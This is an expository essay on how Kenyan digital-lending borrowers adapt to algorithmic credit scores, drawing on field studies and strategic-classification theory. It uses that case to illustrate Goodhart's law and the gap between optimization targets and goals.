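# How borrowers adapt to algorithmic credit scores, and what this shows about optimization targets

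## How phone-based lenders score borrowers, and what the score is for

Digital credit consists of small, short-term loans that people apply for, receive and repay by phone, usually without any human decision. The lender computes a score from a person's data and uses it to determine whether they get a loan and how large it is. Borrowers can see that something about their phone use affects the score, and some try to work out what. Once they act on their guesses, their data may no longer resemble the data used to build the score, and the score may stop predicting what it used to predict. People who train AI systems on a measurable stand-in for what they want face a similar problem.

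Kenya is the natural place to study this. Gubbins and Totolo report in *Digital Credit in Kenya* that getting a consumer loan from a Kenyan bank in 2006 required a trip of about nine kilometers to the nearest branch, a talk with a loan officer, a file of documents and often collateral. As late as 2016, borrowers waited 11 days on average for a loan of any type. M-Shwari, the country's first digital loan, launched in 2012. The bank that offered it had 13,000 open loan accounts the year before the launch, and made over 20 million M-Shwari loans to 2.6 million people in the first two years.

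### A first loan

A market trader who has a phone and a mobile-money account but has never borrowed from a bank can apply for a loan through M-Pesa, the payment service that the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. The loans on the M-Pesa menu include M-Shwari, which NCBA Bank runs with Safaricom, and KCB M-Pesa, from Kenya Commercial Bank. Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo describe the steps in *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power*. The trader opens a bank account from the handset, moves some money into it from M-Pesa and asks for a loan. A program computes a score from airtime records, mobile-money transactions and other data, and the decision follows automatically. The bank, not Safaricom, carries the loan on its books.

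The first loan is small and expensive. Upadhyaya and colleagues cite 2021 estimates that put the annual rate at 49 percent for KCB M-Pesa and 91 percent for M-Shwari. At those rates, borrowing KSh 1,000 for thirty days costs roughly KSh 40 from KCB M-Pesa and KSh 75 from M-Shwari. When parliament capped interest rates in 2016, NCBA and Safaricom escaped the cap by persuading a court that M-Shwari charged fees rather than interest.

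If the trader repays on time, the lender has new evidence about that person and will usually raise their loan limit, the most it will currently lend them. Borrowers commonly take a series of small loans, each making a larger one possible. If the trader does not repay, the lender can report the default to a credit reference bureau, a company that collects repayment records and passes them to other lenders. Kenyan lenders long reported mostly negative information, when they reported at all, so the bureaus worked as a blacklist. A good record with one lender did little to help a borrower with the next, and the borrower largely had to start again from a small loan.

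The trader could instead download an independent app such as Tala or Branch. These companies take no deposits and cannot see M-Pesa transaction records the way Safaricom's partner banks can, so they ask the user's permission to read the phone. Gubbins and Totolo report that the two apps used call logs, GPS location, social-network data and contact lists, among other things. Google has since barred loan apps from accessing users' contacts. The 2021 estimate of both apps' rates was 180 percent a year, or nearly KSh 150 on the same thirty-day loan, though the apps could lower the rate as a customer built up a history.

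Fuliza, which Safaricom started with NCBA and KCB in 2019, is an overdraft. When a trader tries to pay a supplier and the M-Pesa balance is too low, an offer to cover the gap appears immediately. The trader doesn't have to go through a separate loan menu, and there is hardly any application step. In the first half of 2022, Kenyans borrowed KSh 1.6 billion a day through Fuliza.

Lenders also change the data they use in these decisions. The Star's *KCB rides on data to disburse digital loans* (2026) reported that KCB draws on repayment data from the Hustler Fund, a government-backed loan scheme. According to Pulse's *New scoring models push KCB mobile loans to Sh1.5B per day*, the bank also added the money customers receive through M-Pesa and through PesaLink, a transfer service between banks. This increased the number of people it had scored in advance and raised their limits. A shopkeeper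 who asks customers to pay by M-Pesa instead of cash might therefore get a higher limit without any change in the business, and borrowers trade similar advice.

### How large the market is

The official statistics cover only part of this lending. Until 2021, Kenya's central bank had no authority over lenders that took no deposits. An act that year let it license them as digital credit providers, after complaints about high costs, abusive debt collection and misuse of personal data. The act left out M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa and Fuliza because the banks behind them were already supervised.

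By 1 October 2026, the central bank had licensed 281 of these providers, out of more than 900 applications, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). Their outstanding loans totalled KSh 153.8 billion (about US$1.18 billion) in June 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to central bank data reported in The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026).

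The central bank's licensing announcements give a slightly newer figure of 9.6 million loans worth KSh 165.1 billion in August 2026. This almost certainly covers only loans still on the books, although the announcements describe the loans as "granted" or "issued", which sounds like everything providers ever lent. Earlier figures in the series are KSh 76.8 billion for June 2025, in Odeny's *CBK licenses 27 more Digital Credit Providers, raising total to 153* (2025); KSh 109.8 billion for November 2025, in People Daily's *CBK licenses 42 more digital lenders*; and 8.37 million loans worth KSh 150.56 billion for May 2026, in the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). Capital FM's *CBK* (2026), an article on the central bank's annual supervision report, gives KSh 110.1 billion of gross outstanding loans for December 2025, which fits this series. The June 2025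 figure is also half of the outstanding total for June 2026.

The average digital loan balance in Kenya was KSh 16,341 in December 2025, up 17.4 percent in a year, according to Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow*. Licensed providers also finance assets and businesses, which probably raises the average. The Central Bank of Kenya reports in its *Financial Sector Stability Report* (2025) that most of their loans are below KSh 20,000, with terms of one week to two months.

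Banks also lend by phone, and their total is probably larger. Researchers cited by Upadhyaya and colleagues estimated around 2019 that Safaricom and its partner banks held over 80 percent of the digital loan market. KCB alone now lends about KSh 1.5 billion a day by mobile.

### How a lender trains a score

The idea of using ordinary phone records in place of a credit history goes back to a proposal the economist Daniel Björkegren posted in 2010. Björkegren and Grissen reported the full test in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (2017), and their procedure shows how such scores generally work.

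A lender first needs past loans with known results. Björkegren and Grissen got theirs from a South American phone company that was moving prepaid customers onto monthly bills, in effect lending each of them about $30 a month. The data covered 7,068 customers who accepted. The company counted anyone more than 15 days overdue as a defaulter, and 11 percent of these customers were. Repayment by that definition was the target the score had to predict.

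The researchers computed about 5,500 features, or measured inputs, from each customer's call and text records, which typically covered the 16 weeks before the customer switched. These included how erratic a person's usage was, whether it was growing, whether it followed a weekly or monthly rhythm, and how many places the person regularly took the phone. They chose features that could plausibly relate to repayment. For example, usage that repeats monthly may indicate a salary, and a smoothly managed phone balance may indicate careful budgeting. No single feature was a strong predictor, and the best had a correlation with repayment of only about 0.16 in absolute value.

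A statistical model then combines the features into one prediction. The researchers split the customers into five groups, fitted the model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. They reported accuracy as the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. A model that guesses has an AUC of about 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

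Standard models on phone data reached 0.71 to 0.76. Models on credit bureau records reached at most 0.57, though many of the files were thin. A more cautious phone model compared people only with others who switched in the same week. The fifth of customers it rated riskiest defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth it rated safest. Among customers with bureau files, lending only to the half this model rated safer would have produced a default rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 9.7 percent using bureau scores. This is a useful gain for a lender with no other data, but the model is still far from reliably predicting who will repay.

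The company in the study had lent permissively in order to learn, so the researchers could see how risky customers behaved. Most lenders cannot, because they observe repayment only among people they accepted. Björkegren and Grissen call this the "missing labels" problem. One use of a small first loan is to find out whether an applicant repays while risking little money.

The company introduced a similar scoring system only after the pilot, so the customers in the data had no reason to change their calls to suit it. The accuracy figures therefore describe phone behavior before anyone adapted to a score.

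Even so, the standard models lost accuracy when the researchers trained them on earlier customers and tested them on later ones. The best fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and the other from 0.71 to 0.63. One of the cautious same-week models held steady, at 0.62 and then 0.64. The test used only one later period and shorter phone histories, so some of the drop may be due to noise or thinner data. Still, the result is a warning against blaming borrowers when a score gets worse after launch, because patterns in phone data can fade even if nobody is gaming the score.

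### Goodhart's law, and three ways a score can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. In lending, a link between steady phone use and repayment comes from people who had no reason to make their phone use look steady. Borrowers gain that reason when a lender rewards steady phone use with loans.

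This warning is sound, but it is too vague to help a lender identify what has gone wrong. To be more precise, let *x* be a person's features, *y* the outcome (1 if they repay, 0 if they do not), and *s*(*x*) the lender's estimate of the chance that *y* = 1 given *x*. The lender approves anyone whose *s*(*x*) is above a cutoff.

Gaming changes the behavior a lender measures (*x*) without changing whether the borrower repays (*y*). Suppose 100 people apply. Fifty use their phones steadily, and 45 of them would repay. The other fifty use their phones erratically, and 30 of them would repay. A lender that approves only the steady group can expect 90 percent repayment. Now suppose 25 of the erratic users learn that steadiness counts and start spacing out their calls, with no change in their finances. If they are typical of their group, 15 of them will repay. The lender now approves 75 people and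 60 repay, which is 80 percent, although the score still predicts 90. If all fifty erratic users switch, steadiness no longer helps predict who will repay.

If people had instead steadied their phone use by budgeting better, and the budgeting had helped them repay, *x* and *y* would have risen together. A lender should welcome that improvement, but couldn't distinguish it from the previous case using phone records alone.

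Björkegren and Grissen recognized that borrowers might game the score and recommended features that are expensive to fake, such as spending or travel. These features protect the score only if faking them costs more than the loan is worth, and a higher loan limit makes faking more worthwhile.

A loan can also change *y* directly, whatever the borrower does about *x*, an effect called feedback. A larger loan or a heavy charge makes repayment harder, while the prospect of a higher limit or the threat of a bureau listing encourages it. The Central Bank of Kenya's stability report notes that people, especially those with small loans, tend to change their behavior once they have the money, and warns that scoring algorithms may not predict this. The features in that account were accurate on the day of the application, so nobody deceived the lender. The loan then changed the situation that the lender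 had used those features to predict. Feedback can also make a score look more accurate than it is. If a lender charges people it rates as risky so much that they cannot pay, their defaults will seem to confirm the rating.

Even if nobody games the features, the loan has no unforeseen effect, and *s*(*x*) is right about everyone, the score can still fail, because repayment is only a proxy for what people wanted from the lending. The difference between the target, which the score predicts, and the goal, which is what people wanted, is called a target gap. The goal depends on whom one asks. M-Shwari's founders said digital credit would help people through sudden shocks and support the cash flow of small businesses. A lender's shareholders want profit, which is also different from repayment. Yet a borrower who skips meals to pay on time appears in the data as a success. Björkegren and Grissen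 mention that phone data could conceivably predict other outcomes, including a customer's lifetime value to the lender or the social impact of a loan. Lenders can count repayments within weeks, but measuring a loan's social impact takes a study, which largely explains why they train on repayment.

These problems need different responses. Features that are harder to fake help against gaming, but they don't fix a target gap and, if anything, make the lender better at optimizing for the wrong target. To detect feedback, a lender has to give similar applicants different terms and compare how they repay. A target gap doesn't show up in repayment records, however good they are, so finding one requires going back to borrowers and measuring how they fared.

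## What borrowers say they do to raise their scores

Kenyan borrowers talk fairly freely about trying to raise their loan limits. The fullest record of what they say is *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019) by the consultancy MicroSave, which interviewed 50 digital borrowers in towns and villages. Just under half were women, about half ran a business, and around 60 percent had taken two or more loans in the previous year. MicroSave also spoke to 15 lenders and industry experts and analyzed credit bureau records of about 19 million loans from 2016 to 2018.

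Most of the borrowers had started with a limit below $10, too little for what they wanted to do with the money. Most also believed they could raise it by borrowing regularly and repaying early. Some regular users of M-Shwari and KCB M-Pesa saved more and moved more money through M-Pesa to raise their limits. MicroSave presents saving, frequent borrowing and early repayment as "the key determinants" of a customer's score, but interviews with borrowers can establish only what they believed affected their scores.

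Emma Park and Kevin Donovan heard similar things in Nairobi in 2019, when they went to ask about the stock market and found that people would much rather talk about phone loans. *Privacy, Privation, and Person* (Park and Donovan, 2024) reports that borrowers topped up their balances and enrolled friends to improve their standing with the apps, although nobody could see how the apps calculated it. The research was mostly informal, based on more than a decade of fieldwork and conversation in Kenya, with focused interviews of 25 borrowers in 2019 (Donovan and Park, 2022, *Knowledge/Seizure*).

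### Where the advice comes from

MicroSave's interviewees had learned what raises their borrowing limits largely from the marketing messages that lenders constantly send. One described KCB M-Pesa promotions that waived interest for anyone who repaid on the same day, and said, "This encourages me to borrow more and repay early." Tala sorted its customers into bronze, silver and gold groups by how much they borrowed.

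Some lenders also rewarded customers for referring friends. Young borrowers in particular told MicroSave that they did this to get both an interest-free loan and a higher limit. If referrals did raise limits, those lenders were letting marketing influence their risk decisions, since referring a friend is probably weak evidence that a borrower will repay.

Friends and relatives pass on advice too. MicroSave found that women and people on low incomes relied heavily on word of mouth, and that people who had difficulty reading often had a friend help them through the procedure. Donovan and Park (2019), in *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah*, found that debt was a common topic in Kenya's pubs and WhatsApp groups. Tips could easily spread there, but general talk about debt is weak evidence that any particular tip did.

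The press also offers advice, most of it tame. K24 Digital's *How to game mobile money lenders to increase your loan limit*, which seems to date from about 2019, tells readers that lenders start new customers on small loans and that prompt repayment leads to bigger ones. Despite its headline, the article suggests no other tactic. A Daily Nation columnist whom Donovan and Park quote in *Knowledge/Seizure* wrote happily in January 2019 about being on good terms with Tala, and warned readers to pay their debts.

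The government gives this sort of advice too. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes a live online broadcast in which the senior official for small-business policy promoted the Hustler Fund and told listeners that "your behavior is your property". New borrowers from the fund started with a limit as low as KSh 500, so the promise of a higher limit later was a large part of the appeal.

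Much of what MicroSave calls gaming is therefore borrowers doing what lenders and officials told them to. Whether this makes a score less informative depends on the tactic.

### Repaying early

MicroSave lists early repayment among the ways borrowers game the system, which is odd because the score is supposed to predict repayment. The news outlet Coda Story reports that market women who sell produce are among M-Shwari's savviest customers and tend to repay within a single working day. That fits a business that buys stock in the morning and sells it by evening. MicroSave describes a similar group of "repayers", who borrow mainly to restock and understand that paying on time raises their limit. If the prospect of a higher limit makes a trader more careful with money, the lender gains a better customer, which is improvement in the sense introduced earlier.

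Still, MicroSave's label is partly right. Someone who borrows KSh 500, leaves it untouched and returns it that evening has also repaid early. The lender learns that this person can hold on to KSh 500 for a day, which helps little in deciding whether to lend them KSh 10,000 for a month. M-Shwari would charge a fee of about KSh 38 on a KSh 500 loan taken only for the record, while the KCB promotion made this kind of manipulation free.

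It is hard to say how many people take loans only to raise their limits. Interviewees said they borrowed often to raise their limits, and the KCB customer said the promotion led to more borrowing. But a trader who borrows every week to restock may also be glad that this helps raise the limit, so the same loan can have both motives.

Business owners told MicroSave that their limits rose with successive loans, while limits for young people, casual laborers and the unemployed grew slowly or hardly at all. The interviews fit two explanations. The business owners may really have been able to repay larger loans, and their scores reflected this. Or they may have had more money passing through their phones, which would raise a score based on account activity even if they were no more reliable.

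### Moving money through an account

MicroSave profiles Naomi, a 47-year-old woman who farms tea with her husband near Nairobi and runs a small grocery shop. She is also treasurer of her *chama*, an informal savings group. Her first digital loan was $5, and frequent borrowing later raised her limit to $20. She regularly deposits her *chama* savings in her M-Pesa wallet to raise it further.

If the money stays in the wallet, Naomi has savings for a bad week and is probably a safer borrower. If it soon goes back out to the group, the lender sees a busier account, but her finances haven't changed. Her motive is the same in both cases, so a lender couldn't tell by asking about it whether the deposits make her a safer borrower. That depends on whether she can draw on the money when a payment is due.

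Some of MicroSave's other interviewees described "trading with money from diverse sources". This vague phrase presumably means running money from elsewhere through the account to make business look busier. Of the tactics that ordinary borrowers describe, this comes closest to pure gaming, if the extra money isn't theirs to repay loans with.

Lenders know that borrowers try to raise their scores. Mwesigwa and colleagues spent February to November 2025 among the people who build and sell credit scores in Nairobi, and interviewed 30 of them and others around the industry. A data scientist at a large bank told them that customers could work out that a busy, well-funded account led to a higher borrowing limit, which made the measure "subject to manipulation". So the bank capped how far such activity could raise anyone's limit. It based 85 percent of the final score on credit bureau data and 15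 percent on its own internal score, and checked how much the customer could afford.

If both parts run from 0 to 100 and account activity affects only the internal one, a customer who raised the internal score from 0 to 100 would gain just 15 points overall. That limits the reward for gaming, but Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a draft report for the World Bank which found that bureau data covered only 40 percent of Kenya's micro, small and medium-sized businesses. A bank that relies on bureau data to discourage gaming will know little about the rest, the people phone-based scoring was supposed to help.

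A startup in the same study had a different problem with account activity. Its first model relied on the total money moving through a person's accounts over six months and how much the outflows varied. The company assumed that people with a lot of money coming and going would easily repay a KSh 500 loan, but only about 20 percent of the loans were repaid. An employee explained that the money was real, but these customers didn't much mind small penalties, had loans from five or six lenders, and paid when they felt like it.

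### Borrowing from one lender to repay another

MicroSave's interviewees said they had several digital loans at once mainly because loan limits were too low to cover what they needed and terms were so short that they sometimes borrowed from one lender to pay another. MicroSave calls people who manage several loans this way "jugglers". They set aside income for each debt as it falls due and pay their traditional loans first.

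A borrower who repays one loan on time with a second gets a good, accurate record with the first lender. But the borrower now owes the second lender instead, usually with new charges added, and the first lender may raise the limit of someone who is less able to pay than before. This borrower may only be trying to avoid default, unlike one who passes money through an account to look better to lenders.

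Park and Donovan heard repeatedly of people turning to cousins and friends, rather than a second lender, to cover phone loans. One woman, Lelei, took out a loan for a cousin who was already in trouble with digital debt. She expected the cousin never to repay and doubted she could find the money herself, and she did default. She said the cousin had taught her many skills and that they had "done life together". Her record then showed a default that began with her cousin's debts. Other borrowers look reliable partly because a relative pays. Their scores may still reflect something real about their families, since a relative who helped once may help again.

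These situations are hard to tell apart in the data. MicroSave found that 26.4 percent of borrowers with more than one digital loan had taken two consecutive loans within 30 days. In one part of its report, MicroSave calls this "a definite indicator of identity fraud". In another, it cites the same figure as evidence of people on low incomes coping with irregular earnings. MicroSave doesn't raise a third possibility, that some of these borrowers were repaying early and promptly borrowing again, as lenders' advertising encouraged. The average digital loan lasted 30 days, so someone who did this after a week would be counted too. The figure is consistent with all three explanations, so it can't be a definite indicator of any of them.

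### Extra SIM cards and other people's identities

Some borrowers change SIM cards to escape a debt, according to earlier studies that Mwesigwa and colleagues cite. A new number can separate a person from a bad record, at least with lenders who identify customers mainly by phone number. These lenders then treat the defaulter as a new customer, though the new number doesn't make the person look like a better payer.

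But a phone number's confusing history often has an innocent explanation, and an honest customer can inherit a previous owner's record. Park and Donovan describe a Kenyan living in Malawi who lost the Safaricom line tied to his bank accounts and government services, because the company reassigns numbers after six months without an airtime purchase. A former telecoms engineer told Mwesigwa and colleagues that a single number might have had six or seven owners, many of them borrowers, and that lenders often failed to keep track.

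Organized fraudsters can learn a lender's rule faster than ordinary borrowers can. In 2015, Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to infer a lender's rule and taken $30,000 in a day. Thirty cards would let one person pose as thirty applicants, vary how each behaved and compare the results. An ordinary borrower has one history and sees one limit at a time, so learning the rule takes months, and much of what the borrower infers may be based on coincidence.

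Most people who save or repay early to raise their limit expect to keep borrowing, and they have something to lose if they default. A fraudster does not intend to repay, and someone else or no one gets blacklisted. As more ordinary borrowers adopt a tactic, the link between score and repayment may weaken a little, but a fraudster who has found the scoring rule can make it worthless for a whole batch of loans within hours.

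All the lenders MicroSave consulted in 2019 regarded identity fraud as a serious threat. They blamed fast approvals and the ease of collecting personal details in a country where office buildings routinely ask visitors to sign a register or leave an ID card. Fraudsters used stolen details to build up good profiles and get higher limits, and the victims often found out only when a credit bureau listed them as defaulters. A bank that takes 85 percent of its score from bureau data will then mark down the victim for a loan that a thief took from another lender. MicroSave suggests that some of the defaults recorded against women over 55 may come from relatives who borrowed with the women's IDs and never meant to repay.

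Fraudsters can also take over a number that is still in use. Park and Donovan cite a 2018 survey suggesting that this had happened to a quarter of Kenya's 43 million mobile phone users. Fraudsters usually do it by persuading the phone company to issue a replacement SIM card, which gives them access to the owner's mobile money and presumably to the owner's standing with lenders.

By 2019, OKash was asking applicants for a photo of their face and national ID, Branch had staff reviewing suspicious applications, and Tala used machine learning to look for anomalies. The startup that Mwesigwa and colleagues studied watched for devices with an unusual number of applications. An employee gave the example of a phone used for 20 applications in ten days under four numbers. More recently, Ngugi reported in *Booming digital credit triggers fresh push for fraud control* that Kenyan digital lenders were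 strengthening identity checks and fraud detection as mobile borrowing grew.

None of this does much about ordinary adaptation. Naomi would pass every identity check, because she is who she says she is. And capping the effect of account activity won't stop someone who has stolen the identity of a person with an excellent bureau record. Mwesigwa and colleagues also warn that as lenders try to anticipate manipulation, they start to treat ordinary habits as suspicious and collect more data to check.

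### How common the tactics are, and whether they work

Fifty interviews can show that a practice exists, but not what share of Kenya's millions of borrowers follow it. MicroSave also chose people who had already used digital credit, most of them more than once, so it would have heard less from anyone who tried to raise a limit, failed and gave up.

CGAP's *A Digital Credit Revolution* reports on surveys of more than 3,000 Kenyans and 4,500 Tanzanians, conducted with FSD Kenya and FSD Tanzania, which promote access to finance. About half of the digital borrowers in each country said they had repaid a loan late at some point. Early repayment may be the most widely known advice, but many borrowers can't or don't follow it. The detailed accounts of tactics come from Kenya, and they may not apply in Nigeria, India, Indonesia and China, where borrowers deal with different lenders who use different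 data.

Borrowers may also leave things out of their answers. In the CGAP survey, 12 percent of Kenyan digital borrowers said they had defaulted. In the bureau records that MicroSave analyzed, 38 percent of digital borrowers had at least one loan more than 90 days overdue. The two figures cover different groups and use different definitions, so the gap doesn't directly measure concealment. But it is large enough to suggest caution about what borrowers say on less respectable subjects, such as borrowing under a second number.

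Borrowers' answers also depend on the interviewer's questions. For *Fintech for the poor?*, Kim and Duvendack (2025) interviewed borrowers in Nairobi's informal settlements about consumer protection, and report blacklisting, high interest rates and aggressive debt collection that caused mental distress. Many of these borrowers might also have had views on how to raise a loan limit if asked.

Borrowers can't easily tell whether a tactic works, because lenders usually raise limits after repayment anyway. Someone who repays three loans, saves a little more and refers a friend will probably see a higher limit, but can't know which of these raised it. Experiences like this can keep a useless tactic spreading for years. The bank's cap on the effect of account activity gives some reason to think that moving money around once worked there, but its customers may have kept doing it long after it stopped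 helping.

It is even harder to tell whether the tactics made the scores worse at predicting repayment. That would require comparing how reliably two groups repaid: people who built up their balances to raise their scores, and people who had the same balances for other reasons. The borrowers know why they moved the money and the lender knows who repaid, but neither knows both.

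## Models of people who respond to a scoring rule

Theorists get around this gap by assuming what borrowers want and what they must give up to change a feature. They then work out what borrowers will do and ask which rule the lender should choose. Computer scientists call this subject strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant.

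Jury first publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and can change their features from *x* to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′), which both players know. Contestant picks the *x*′ that maximizes *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′), the benefit of being accepted minus the cost of the change. Jury wants its decision to match the correct classification of Contestant's original features.

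Under that last condition, every change people make in the model is gaming. In the paper's example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and starts counting books when it admits pupils. Parents can respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

### A lender that expects a response

Suppose that people who naturally keep at least KSh 1,000 in their mobile wallets repay their loans, and that nobody else does. A loan is worth KSh 100 to any applicant. Keeping an extra KSh 100 in the wallet costs KSh 20, so an applicant will add as much as KSh 500 to get the loan. If the lender publishes a cutoff of KSh 1,000, everyone with more than KSh 500 gets in. If it publishes a cutoff of KSh 1,500, only people who started above KSh 1,000 find the top-up worthwhile, so the lender accepts exactly the people who would repay.

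This is a strategy-robust rule, fitted to how people will behave once they respond to it. The lender has raised the cutoff by as much as people are willing to raise their scores. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) similarly finds that the designer of a test can gain by setting a harder standard than the true one, but never by setting an easier one.

Good borrowers pay for the accuracy. Someone who naturally keeps KSh 1,010 used to qualify without doing anything, and now spends KSh 98 to get a loan worth KSh 100. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) points out that the mere threat of gaming can force qualified people to make this kind of extra effort.

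A lender can find the right cutoff by hand when there is one feature, but has to search for the best rule when there are thousands. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change is the cost of where a person ends up minus the cost of where they began, as with buying books. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that finding the best rule overall is computationally intractable, and studies rules that are only locally best.

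Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They made rough assumptions about how much a spammer would lose by making each change to a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, would defeat the message's purpose. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when these assumptions were somewhat wrong and there was only a little gaming. The spam was real but the gaming was simulated, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in the assumed losses, but it doesn't show that spammers behave as they do in the model.

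### One feature and one weight

Lenders also decide how much to lend, so it helps to have a model in which a higher score always brings a bit more. Let a person's natural feature be *x*, and let the score give it a weight *b*. Raising the feature by *d* gains the person *bd*. Suppose it costs *cd*²/2, so that small changes are cheap and each further step costs more. The person chooses *d* to maximize

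*bd* − *cd*²/2.

The slope of this expression is *b* − *cd*, which is zero when *d* = *b*/*c*. The lender therefore sees *x* + *b*/*c* instead of *x*.

The size of the change doesn't depend on *x*, so good and bad risks who find manipulation equally easy inflate the feature by the same amount. Doubling the weight doubles the inflation. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use the same response and note that it also fits people who find manipulation equally easy but differ in how much they want the reward. A borrower desperate for cash will therefore behave like one who finds manipulation easy.

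Now let the outcome be *y* = *x* + noise, where *x* has mean 0 and variance 1. Write *g* = 1/*c* for how easily a person can manipulate the feature. People differ in *g*, independently of *x*, with variance *s*² (here *s* is just a number, not the score function from earlier). The lender multiplies the feature it sees by *b* and subtracts a constant so that scores are right on average. The score then misses *x* by

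−(1 − *b*)*x* + *b*²(*g* − average *g*),

and the average squared error, beyond the noise that no score could predict, is

(1 − *b*)² + *s*²*b*⁴.

The first term is the loss from making too little use of an informative feature. The second is the damage from unequal gaming, which grows quickly with *b* because a higher weight leads people to manipulate the feature more and gives that manipulation more influence on the score.

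If everyone can game the score equally well, *s*² = 0 and the best weight is 1. Everyone raises the feature by the same amount, so the lender can subtract that amount and predict without error. Each person still spends 1/(2*c*) on the manipulation and gains nothing relative to anyone else, though anyone who stopped would fall behind.

With *s*² = 1, the result is very different:

| Weight *b* | Error from underusing the feature | Error from unequal gaming | Total |
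|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A lender that fits its score to data from before the launch, when nobody had a reason to manipulate anything, will choose *b* = 1, the naive weight. Its error is then 1, the same as if it ignored the feature and gave everyone the same score. The best weight solves 2*b*³ + *b* = 1, which gives a weight of about 0.59 and an error of about 0.29.

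To see why a lower weight helps, suppose *g* is either 1 or 3, with half the population at each value. One borrower has *x* = 1 and finds manipulation hard (*g* = 1). Another has *x* = −1 and finds it easy (*g* = 3). At a weight of 1, both show the lender a feature of 2, so the lender can't tell them apart. At a weight of 0.59, they show 1.59 and 0.77, so the better borrower has the higher feature.

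If the loan becomes twice as valuable to everyone, people respond twice as strongly, which has the same effect as raising *s*² from 1 to 4. The best weight falls to about 0.42, and the error at that weight rises to about 0.46. A lender that raises its loan limits may therefore make its own data less informative.

### Putting less weight on data that people can change

Economists had studied this as a signaling problem. In Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019), people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability. An observer sees one number that mixes the two. As the stakes rise, the number reflects gaming ability more and natural action less.

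Frankel and Kartik conclude that a designer should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than the statistics seem to justify. Cutting the weight in the example from 1 to 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the error from underusing the feature and removes 0.34 from the error due to gaming. The commitment is hard to keep because once people respond to the lower weight by gaming the feature less, fresh data will make a higher weight look better. A lender that keeps refitting its score settles at a weight of about 0.68 instead.

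These models suggest that credit scores should give more weight to the length of a person's credit history and less to the share of available credit they are using, if the history is harder to manipulate. The Nairobi bank's limit on the effect of account activity follows much the same logic.

The advice depends on who does the gaming. If people with low natural features inflate them most, and gaming is mild, the visible differences between people shrink and the best weight can exceed 1. The argument can also reverse if the ability to game is useful information for the lender. A trader who can gather money from friends to raise her balance may be able to do the same when a payment is due, which would make her a safer borrower.

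*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019) extends the model to several features. If two features are equally informative but people differ twice as much in their ability to distort one of them, the best score shifts weight to the other. Accuracy depends on how much people's ability to fake a feature varies, not on how easy the feature is to fake on average. The usual advice to choose features that are hard to fake is therefore only partly right, because a feature that is hard for most people to fake but easy for a few may reduce accuracy more than an easy one that everybody fakes.

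Ball also addresses the commitment problem, with a model in which an intermediary sees the features and passes only a score to the lender. The score underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others so that it is still right on average. The lender would like to reweight the features but can't, because it never sees them. The model might describe FICO, the company behind the dominant US credit score. It fits Kenyan phone lending less well, since lenders there typically collect the raw data themselves.

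Adding randomness to discourage gaming only makes decisions worse in Ball's model, where borrowers care about the average outcome and the score is linear. Braverman and Garg view randomness more favorably for accept-or-reject decisions. The two results are compatible because a sharp cutoff gives people just below it a strong reason to cheat. Random decisions near the cutoff can weaken that reason, but a linear score has no cutoff.

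### Gaming and improvement

All of these models leave out improvement, the kind of change a lender would welcome. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a scoring rule can get people to improve rather than game the rule.

In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the features that these actions produce. Their example is a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. The teacher can't see which of these the student did, but can choose how much each mark counts.

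The records a lender scores can change which activity raises a borrower's score most. Suppose an hour spent budgeting adds 2 points to each of a borrower's two records, balance and repayment. An hour spent passing other people's money through the account adds 3 points to the balance record alone, and an hour spent arranging loans elsewhere to cover payments adds 3 to the repayment record alone. If the score uses only the balance record, passing money through raises it by 3 points and budgeting raises it by 2. If the score averages the two records, budgeting raises it by 2 points and either trick raises it by 1.5.

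But suppose each trick added 5 points. A borrower who split the hour between them would then add 2.5 points to both records, more than budgeting would add to either. No weights could make budgeting worthwhile, and neither could any more complicated rule that rewards better records. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule can encourage the effort the evaluator wants unless people can put that effort into something else that produces better features. If any reasonable rule works, a simple weighted sum does too.

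The evaluator in this model already knows which kinds of effort are worth encouraging. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) show in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that getting this knowledge is the hard part. They prove that any procedure for designing rules that reward improvement must solve a causal inference problem.

Suppose people with larger savings balances repay more often. The money might help them make payments in a bad week, or careful people might both save and repay, with the balance itself having no effect on repayment. The records could be identical in both cases. Rewarding savings will raise repayment if the money helps people pay, but otherwise it will only raise balances.

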